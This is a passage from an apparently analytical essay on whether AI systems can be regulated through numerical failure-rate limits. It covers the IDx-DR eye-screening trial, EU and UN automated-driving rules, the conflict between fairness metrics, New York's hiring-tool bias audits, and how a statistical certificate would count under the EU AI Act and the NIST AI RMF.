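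The trial set limits on two kinds of error. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.

| | Floor for the statistical test | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

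Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The low end of the confidence interval is above the target for specificity but below it for sensitivity. The trial showed with high confidence that the system finds more than 75% of cases, but a true figure of 82% would also fit the data. A regulator that publishes a single limit should therefore specify whether the estimate or the low end of the interval must meet it. If the true sensitivity were 87.2%, a trial would need nearly 900 patients with the disease, compared with the 198 in this one, to have an even chance of putting the whole interval above 85%.

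Abràmoff and colleagues took steps to avoid overstating the system's accuracy. Forty participants lacked complete expert grading. When they assumed that the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but the low end of the confidence interval was still above the 75% floor. They had also recruited extra high-risk patients to get enough cases, and they corrected the specificity figure to account for that.

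Measured sensitivity also depends on the test conditions. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's better reference images, which revealed disease that the laboratory's images could not.

The paper gives little reason for choosing 85% over 80% or 90%, beyond citing "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". Three earlier studies provide a human baseline, in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. A miss would matter most in patients whose disease threatened their sight, and the system detected 37 of the 38 such patients.

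In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

### How regulators treat AI devices now

The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires clinical tests of sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either, so the trial's limits did not become a general rule. Manufacturers can usually bring a later device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An earlier device's performance can therefore become an informal benchmark.

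The practice of discussing each trial with the FDA has continued. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, tested an improved version at eight clinics in 2023. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the FDA again gave input on the endpoints and statistical testing. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a competing system, which together included more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the system.

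Since late 2022, US law has also allowed medical device manufacturers to get certain software updates approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them, and the criteria an updated version must meet. The provider of a frequently updated hiring program would need something similar to avoid a full new assessment for each update.

In the EU, a notified body judges the clinical evidence for most AI devices that need outside assessment. The law usually sets no numerical limit, but the common specification for HIV tests does set one.

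### Deaths per hour of automated driving

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a numerical risk limit but do not make it binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A note suggests an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, mainly by adapting definitions and adding rules for automated valet parking.

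The suggested figure is stricter than it may look. The US death rate for 2013 works out at about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours at 25 miles an hour, the average speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for test cars. At 50 miles an hour the rate would double, because a driver covers twice the distance in an hour. Slow vehicles can therefore meet an hourly limit more easily, and an authority has to compare each vehicle with human drivers on similar roads.

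A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to confirm the figure at 95% confidence, which is not feasible before approval. It therefore has to combine road tests with simulations and track tests of selected situations, including faults in the vehicle. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published guidance on safety targets, acceptance criteria and how scenario tests fit with the other evidence. The figure helps determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but no single test shows that the vehicle meets it.

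Some driving limits are much easier to check. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It specifies when such a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. If the automated car is travelling v metres per second faster than the other vehicle, it must generally avoid a crash when the time to collision is more than:

v/12 + 0.35 seconds

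At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, that is about 1.2 seconds. A tester can stage the manoeuvre on a track and see whether the cars touch. Passing the test shows what the car can do in that situation, but not how often it will crash on the road.

The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving cover many more situations, so they rely more on argument. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a form of assurance case, showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities examine the safety case alongside an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use. The manufacturer can use accident rates and test results as evidence, but the rules set no crash rate that every vehicle must meet.

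### Where a limit could work for other AI systems

In all three sectors, somebody could count the harm and compare it with an existing record. British regulators had accident statistics, the IDx-DR team had studies of ophthalmologists, and the European Commission had data on road deaths. Each limit also applied to a narrow task or a specific kind of failure.

A health authority would have a basis for setting numerical limits for a melanoma detector, much as with IDx-DR, because a biopsy can establish whether a mole is cancerous and researchers can measure how many cancers dermatologists find.

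Setting a limit for the hiring program is harder because reviewers may disagree about who was qualified, and there is no reliable general figure for how often recruiters wrongly reject people. An authority could have independent panels estimate this rate by reassessing samples of rejected applications from many employers. In credit scoring, lenders know which borrowers failed to repay, but usually not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A general-purpose language model has no single task that a limit could apply to, and there is no agreed way to count some harms to fundamental rights.

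Copying aviation's numerical limits would not reproduce its safety record. Rushby attributes that record partly to thorough accident investigations, slow change, and a small number of experienced companies. He suggests that a single standard may suit aircraft better than medical devices because aircraft are all fundamentally similar. The systems on the AI Act's high-risk list differ from one another even more than medical devices do, and many of their providers are new to safety regulation.

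### Who could set the limit

In the EU, the most direct way to set a numerical limit would be for the European Commission to adopt a common specification. The AI Act allows this if, for example, the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard that the Commission has requested. A provider could use another method but would have to justify that it was at least equivalent. For aircraft and road vehicles, the Commission can put limits in the rules for those sectors. National authorities can judge whether a particular system is safe enough, but they can't set a limit for the whole EU market.

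In the US, NIST can publish a recommended figure but can't enforce it. The FDA, the FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set binding requirements for the products they regulate. No federal agency has a similar general power over the accuracy of hiring programs, so a national limit on wrongful rejections would probably need a new law from Congress. States could also pass laws for employers within their borders.

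NHTSA has set a limit for one of Levy and Perl's examples. As issued, its 2024 automatic braking rule requires new cars from September 2029 to stop without hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to pass tests with pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Like the UN rule for vehicles that cut in, it requires a level of performance in specific situations but sets no limit on failures per hour.

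Neither the EU nor the US appears to have begun setting maximum failure rates for hiring, credit scoring or most other uses in Annex III. The Commission has the clearest legal route to setting them, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

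## Whether harm to fundamental rights can be measured

Harm to fundamental rights is harder to count than plane crashes or missed cases of eye disease. Annex III of the AI Act lists most of its uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration control, mainly because they threaten people's rights. Statistics can reveal part of that harm, particularly where a system treats one group worse than another. But the usual measures of fair treatment conflict with one another, and some rights have no obvious failure rate.

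### What counts as a failure

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply through the hiring program and 500 of them have a disability. The program wrongly rejects 40 of the disabled applicants and 10 of the others. Its overall failure rate exactly meets a 0.5% limit, but it wrongly rejects 8% of disabled applicants and about 0.1% of everyone else. Separate failure rates for each group would expose the problem.

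They would not help if the definition of "qualified" were unfair. For example, if an employer required ten years of unbroken employment, the program could apply that rule without error and still reject far more women than men, because more women take time off to raise children. This could be indirect discrimination, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes as an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. EU law allows such a rule only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

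The definition covers disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, so a provider can look for it before release. In court, a gap between groups can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but it does not by itself establish that the program discriminates. The judges still decide whether the disadvantage is "particular" and whether the employer has justified it. A larger test sample makes the measurement of the gap more precise but does not help them decide whether the disadvantage is justified.

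### Fairness measures that conflict

The best-known dispute about measuring fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and both claims were right.

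Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that really does reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags:

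false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend. In both groups, the tool has 80% precision and misses 20% of reoffenders. In the first group, it flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and 100 of the 500 others, a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 others, a false-positive rate of 5%. The tool is therefore four times as likely to flag someone who would not have reoffended in the first group as in the second.

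The developer can equalise any two of the three measures, but not all three. Each cell below gives the figure for the first group, then the second.

| Measures held equal | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |

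Compared with the first row, the second row has 120 more people wrongly flagged in the second group and no more reoffenders caught. The third row has fewer people wrongly flagged in the first group, but 300 more of that group's reoffenders missed.

An authority that capped the gap in false-positive rates at five percentage points would reject the tool in the first row and approve the one in the second. The same cap on the gap in precision would approve the first and reject the second. An authority that sets a threshold on one measure is therefore choosing between two claims. Equal false-positive rates protect an innocent person's claim to the same risk of a wrongful flag, whatever their group, while equal precision protects the claim that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone who receives one.

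Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 30% should mean that, in each group, 30% of the people who receive it reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judgements too, so handing the decisions back to judges or recruiters would not remove the conflict.

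In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By Chouldechova's equation, that difference would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups. But the base rates may be biased. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will show more reoffending in that group, and some of the tool's apparently correct predictions will reflect policing patterns. Hiring data have the same weakness if past recruiters' decisions determine who counts as qualified.

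Another measure, statistical parity, compares how often a tool selects members of each group, whether or not its selections are correct. It is practical for hiring because it needs no data on who was qualified. But an accurate tool can score badly on it. If 50% of one group and 20% of the other reoffend, a perfect predictor of reoffending would flag the groups at those same unequal rates.

All these measures can miss discrimination against a combination of characteristics. Suppose a hiring program selects 60% of Black men, 20% of Black women, 20% of white men and 60% of white women, from groups of equal size. It then selects 40% of men, 40% of women, 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. Checking combinations would expose the problem, but two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. To show a wrongful rejection rate below 0.5% in each, the provider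 would need nearly 36,000 qualified applications in total, with none of them wrongly rejected.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a numerical test for bias in hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

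US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets the metric but does not require employers to reach 0.8 or any other figure. Article 9 of the AI Act does require a threshold, for a metric that the provider chooses.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median, but the employer's real cut-off may be far from the median. For example, if two equally large groups have normally distributed scores whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is 0.82 at the median. It falls to about 0.60 if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

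Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

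Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This may reflect which reports employers published more than the tools themselves. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could help an applicant sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day for each violation.

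In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since one audit contains many ratios and the later sample was larger. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing, sometimes for most of them. Missing data can hide a large gap. If a tool advances half the men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. If it also rejects 50 people who did not state their sex, and all 50 are women, the true ratio is 0.6.

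In a worst-case calculation of this kind, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely, and the figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits had more basic faults. The law allows test data when an employer lacks enough real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores, which meant the audit measured nothing about the tool.

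Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

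The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, carries out the bias audits the law requires. The city may now enforce the law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

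*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut drew on New York's law but will require written notices instead of audits from October 2027. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a discriminatory result can be enough to break the law there.

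New York's experience is stronger evidence against the design of its law than against measuring discrimination. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, published their own results and often lacked the necessary data. A European authority would need to solve all three problems before a numerical limit could work.

### What the AI Act lets providers measure

The group accuracy figures in Annex IV and the bias checks under Article 10 would supply some of the evidence needed. But Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Digital Omnibus specifies how to measure bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also treats it as an open question what evidence would show that a provider had done enough. The draft standard on bias may eventually help with the method of measurement.

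A provider can usually compare results by sex or age under ordinary data protection rules. For ethnicity, health and other specially protected data, it must rely on the exception in Article 4a. The version of the article on the Future of Life Institute's site requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation and a written record of why other data would not be sufficient. The article also allows deployers to process such data to look for bias, but does not require them to. An employer could therefore choose whether to check the hiring program on its own applicants.

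The ban on sharing the sensitive data and the duty to delete them make results harder to verify. Read literally, they stop an outside researcher from repeating the comparison on the same records. But Levy and Perl's case for public limits depends heavily on repeatable tests. The researcher could recruit volunteers who agree to state their ethnicity, but they may differ from ordinary applicants.

The RMF leaves more to the organisation. Under MEASURE 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias using whichever measures it considers suitable, and documents the results. A US employer that follows the framework still has to obey discrimination law.

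### Rights without a failure rate

Discrimination is the easiest rights violation to measure because it involves a comparison. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects human dignity, good administration and a fair trial, which are harder to measure. For example, a welfare office could use a system that decides every claim correctly but never gives a reason. Its error rate would be zero, yet claimants could not understand or challenge the decisions. The office could count how many letters contain an explanation and how many appeals succeed. Neither figure shows whether the explanations are good enough, and a low number of successful appeals may only mean that people have given up on appealing.

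Credit scoring already has a legal test of this kind. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, sufficient for them to contest the decision. A court can apply that test to the explanation one person received, but it would be much harder to turn the test into a score for a whole system.

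*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. Harms to different rights have no common unit of severity, and the European Commission has said that it could not express the effect on rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues still think that measurement and rights are compatible if the assessment starts with severity and weighs the harm against the system's purpose. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a calculation method that makes their system look less risky and so escape stricter rules.

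Assessors can at least rank harms to rights by severity. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for large online platforms under a different EU law, grades an interference with rights by its severity, duration and reversibility. By those criteria, a month's delay to a loan is less serious than deportation to a dangerous country. But the ranking does not show how many delayed loans would be as bad as one deportation, so an assessor cannot add up the grades and compare the total with a limit.

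Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a mostly descriptive fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses the hiring program is normally exempt.

In a fundamental rights impact assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. No part of the assessment requires a failure rate. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the assessment covers the effect on rights only indirectly, through the risk of harm. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act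 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) models the possible conclusions as categories, such as an unacceptable risk, which means the deployer should not use the system, or acceptable remaining risks.

Such an assessment can cover questions that a test would miss, such as whether a claimant can reach a human official. It can also become a form-filling exercise. The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template to simplify the task, and deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) expects serious practical difficulties, because the review presumably has to consider every Charter right that a system might affect. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) recommends that organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints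 during use, and update the assessment after any material change. These data would at least show whether the original description was right.

### The value of a partial measure

The strongest reason to measure discrimination is that its victims usually cannot see it. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, and only a comparison of thousands of decisions can show that the program rejects disabled people 76 times as often as others. In the EU, that comparison could shift the burden of proof in court. Even New York's flawed audits revealed low impact ratios that applicants could not have discovered otherwise.

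But a good figure can also make an unacceptable system look acceptable. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, which no impact ratio can establish.

The risk is greater when the objection is to the system's purpose. The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a system could have the same error rates for every group and still be illegal, because it would intrude on all of them. Improving its accuracy might make the intrusion worse.

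An authority can reduce this risk by deciding whether a use is permissible before looking at test results. For permitted uses, it could treat a large gap between groups as a reason to withhold the system until the provider justifies or corrects the gap. A small gap would count only as evidence about the groups and the measure tested. The provider of the hiring program would still have to defend the employer's definition of "qualified", and a welfare office to give its reasons.

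## What a certificate would count for under each text

Suppose the provider of the hiring program follows Levy and Perl's proposal as far as current law allows. It sets a limit of 0.5% wrongful rejections and defines the test domain as German-language applications for office jobs. An independent laboratory then draws 598 qualified applications at random from that domain, and the program gets every one right. The provider has a sound statistical certificate that the failure rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence.

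This certificate would be useful evidence under the EU AI Act, but no authority would have to accept it as proof of compliance. It would also support several outcomes in the NIST AI RMF, but no authority would check it under that framework.

### What the provider can do with it

The provider would put the certificate in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. It would help show that the provider had tested against a threshold set in advance, as Article 9 requires, and it would support the accuracy figure that the provider must declare under Article 15. A conformity assessment also covers requirements such as logging and human oversight, which a failure-rate test does not measure, so Levy and Perl overstate the certificate's role when they give it "the same logical role as a traditional conformity assessment".

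They also mistakenly write that Article 9 requires deployers to set up risk management processes, which is the provider's duty. The employer that buys the hiring program has other duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the program, but it does not have to produce the test evidence.

An employer can become a provider, for example by substantially modifying the program so that it selects staff for redundancy. Since July 2026, the original provider has had to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. The old certificate would not cover the new use, because staff records are outside its test domain.

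In the Act, a "certificate" is a document issued by a notified body, which is different from a laboratory's statistical certificate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Article 44, under which these certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five years for Annex I products. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The Act sets no validity period for a laboratory's statistical certificate and gives nobody the power to withdraw it.

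The provider must sign an EU declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the requirements, whatever evidence it holds, and must keep the declaration available to authorities for 10 years. Drawing up the declaration makes the provider responsible for compliance. If the laboratory drew a bad sample, the provider would still have to answer to the authorities, though it might recover its losses from the laboratory under their contract.

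The provider must also register the hiring program in an EU database and upload the declaration and the instructions for use. Most of the database will be public, so a rejected applicant who knew which program the employer used could look up its declared accuracy. The registration form has no field for a statistical certificate, but a provider could use the optional field for a link to additional information to publish the sample size and confidence level.

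### When it would create a presumption of conformity

A certificate would create a presumption of conformity if its method were part of a harmonised standard that the Commission had cited in the Official Journal. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* limits this presumption "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements. Public authorities would then have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. The only AI Act standard cited so far concerns quality management, so a certificate for the hiring program's failure rate creates no presumption of conformity today.

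A future accuracy standard might describe how to draw a random sample and calculate the bound without setting a limit on the failure rate. An authority would then have to presume that a provider using the method had measured its system's failure rate properly, but could still object that 0.5% was too high. The presumption would cover the result only if the standard included both stages of Levy and Perl's framework, the limit and the test.

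Common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself, create the same presumption. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions for adopting them. First, either nobody accepted the Commission's request for standards, or the standards are late, do not comply with the request, or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Commission has not cited a standard that covers the requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

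For accuracy, the first condition is met because the standards were due in August 2025. The second is debatable, since the committee began a new accuracy standard in August 2026. Read literally, the second condition would also prevent the Commission from adopting a common specification with numerical limits after it had cited an accuracy standard without them. The Commission should therefore decide whether it wants such limits before it cites that standard. It must also repeal a common specification when it cites a standard for the same requirements.

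Article 42(1) of the Act offers one narrow presumption that doesn't depend on meeting any standard. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting of its intended use, authorities must presume that the system meets the corresponding data requirement in Article 10(4). A random sample of German office-job applications would help show that the test data meet this condition, but the provider would need separate evidence about its training data.

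### What an authority could do with it

Some systems need outside assessment, such as a face recognition system whose provider has not applied harmonised standards in full. For these, the notified body could accept the certificate as evidence, ask for more evidence or run its own tests. If it refused approval, it would have to tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to find a more lenient assessor.

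Levy and Perl expect outside bodies "operating under Article 33" to audit their certificates. Article 33 covers subcontracting, and subcontractor may be the most realistic role for a statistical laboratory. A notified body could hire a laboratory to run the test but would remain fully responsible for the assessment.

No notified body examines the hiring program, so the first outside check would probably come from a market surveillance authority after the program was on sale. Suppose the authority tests 1,000 new qualified applications from the same domain and finds 12 wrongful rejections. If the true rate were at the declared limit of 0.5%, the authority would expect about five, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be under 1%. It would have good reason to conclude that the declared limit was wrong, and could argue that the instructions for use breached Article 13 by giving an accuracy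 level that employers could not expect.

The certificate would also help an authority build a case against the provider that holds it, because the authority could try to disprove the declared figure. A provider that had declared only "high accuracy" would break the duty to give a level and a metric, but the authority would have no figure to disprove. The risk of being disproved gives cautious providers a reason to declare a looser limit than their tests support, although buyers who compare declared figures would pressure them to declare a tighter one.

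Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also request any documentation that the market surveillance authority holds, and the authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents do not establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body could ask for failure rates by age or disability, which an overall certificate of 0.5% does not contain.

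If the hiring company had built its program on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office would usually replace the national authority. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been able to inspect the premises of providers it supervises, appoint independent experts, and order providers to explain their systems and give access to them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate. The AI Office could use these powers to do a thorough retest if it had enough staff.

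### Which duties a number can meet

A certificate helps with some of the Act's duties more than others. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirements for high-risk systems into 11 groups and lists 66 activities for verifying them. It classes 53 of these as controls, which check processes and documents, and 13 as tests of how the system behaves.

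The table compares their list with what a certificate for an overall failure rate could do. The third column is an assessment of the Act's wording, and the counts come from the closest matching group.

| Duty | Tests among the activities listed by Buscemi and colleagues | Effect of a failure-rate certificate | What the provider would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | 1 of 9 | Supports compliance | Reasons why the residual risk is acceptable, and evidence that feasible design changes would not reduce it |
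| Data (Article 10) | 1 of 9 | Supports compliance | Evidence about the training data and bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 1 of 5 | Supports compliance | The rest of the file |
| Logging (Article 12) | 0 of 4 | No bearing | Automatic logs that work |
| Transparency (Article 13) | 2 of 8 | Supports compliance | An account of what could change the failure rate, and help with interpreting results |
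| Human oversight (Article 14) | 0 of 7 | No bearing | Ways for people to understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | 1 of 1 | Can show compliance | A reason why the certified level is appropriate |
| Robustness (Article 15) | 3 of 5 | Supports compliance | Tests with faults and unusual conditions, and backup plans where suitable |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | 1 of 1 | No bearing | Protection against deliberate attacks |
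| Quality management (Article 17) | 0 of 4 | No bearing | Written procedures that staff follow |

The counts show how much of the assessment consists of checking documents and procedures. They do not measure how much each duty matters, and other researchers could divide the same duties into a different number of activities. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conformity comes from combining controls with tests, "rather than from isolated checks or single metrics".

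Their list is weakest on accuracy, where a number could help most. The only activity there is a calibration check, which tests whether the system's confidence scores match how often it is right. If half of all applicants were qualified, a hiring program that gave everyone a 50% chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The list does include performance evidence, but under technical documentation. Article 9 requires the provider to set its threshold before testing, but none of the list's nine risk management activities checks whether the provider did so.

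Other measurements could support compliance with duties that a failure-rate certificate does not cover. For the human oversight duty, an experiment could measure how often recruiters notice and correct the program's errors. For the cybersecurity duty, a team of attackers could record how many of its attempts succeeded, although this would not predict what other attackers might find.

### Whether the Act covers the braking example

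Levy and Perl's main example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, is largely outside the Act's testing rules. The braking system counts as high-risk because it is a safety component, intended to prevent injuries, and cars need outside approval before sale. But vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9 to 15 and the rules on technical documentation, presumptions and conformity assessment do not apply directly to the system.

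The Act affects vehicles indirectly, through the rules the European Commission makes for them. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the EU's general vehicle safety regulation that requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* shows the same wording in the law on vehicle approval. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026.

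"Taken into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could require carmakers to test against probabilistic thresholds, copy only some of Article 15, or decide that existing vehicle rules already give enough protection. Until the Commission acts, carmakers have no direct duty to comply with Article 9 or 15, so they cannot use a statistical certificate to show compliance with either.

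Vehicle law already has its own braking test, set out in UN Regulation 152. Testers drive a car at targets on a track, and the car may fail no more than 10% of its runs at pedestrian targets. Like other track tests, it gives almost no information about failures per hour. A carmaker could offer a gRoMA result as supporting evidence about the camera software, but not as a replacement for the track test.

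Buscemi and colleagues' main case has a similar problem. They applied their list to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer, and classified the system as high-risk. If it is high-risk because it is a safety component of a vehicle, it belongs under Section B, and the duties they map do not apply to it directly. Their list may well still help Scania's engineers organise their evidence.

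The melanoma detector would have been a better example for Levy and Perl. It is a medical device under Section A, so a notified body would examine the evidence, and Articles 9 to 15 will apply to it directly unless the Commission limits particular duties.

### How it fits the NIST framework

A statistical certificate suits the RMF well, because both compare test results with a limit chosen beforehand. The RMF is voluntary, and it places setting and documenting a risk tolerance under the Map function, while Govern covers the procedures that use the tolerance. Levy and Perl are therefore mistaken when they write that the RMF requires organisations to define their risk tolerance under Govern.

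| What the company has | RMF subcategory it supports |
|---|---|
| A limit of 0.5%, set before the test | MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance |
| A chosen metric, and a list of risks it leaves out | MEASURE 1.1, on selecting metrics |
| A laboratory independent of the developers | MEASURE 1.3, on independent assessment |
| A record of the sample, metric and testing tools | MEASURE 2.1, on documenting tests |
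| A defined test domain | MEASURE 2.5, on validity and how far results generalise |
| A failure rate below the limit | MEASURE 2.6, on safety and risk tolerance |
| A decision to release the program | MANAGE 1.1, on whether to proceed |
| A warning to employers about the remaining errors | MANAGE 1.4, on documenting residual risk |

The certificate would only partly support some of these outcomes. MEASURE 2.6, for example, also covers whether the system can fail safely, which the laboratory did not test. Fairness, security and privacy have separate subcategories, and an overall failure rate is not enough for those.

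NIST does not certify conformity with the RMF or accredit anyone else to do so. A consultant can sell the company an assessment, but it is only the consultant's opinion. Accredited bodies do audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and issue certificates. Those certificates cover how the organisation manages AI and include no maximum failure rate for its products.

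The RMF can still have legal consequences. A customer can write it into a contract and sue if the supplier does not follow it. A US company that falsely advertises that it follows the RMF also risks a claim for deceptive advertising.

### State laws that refer to the framework

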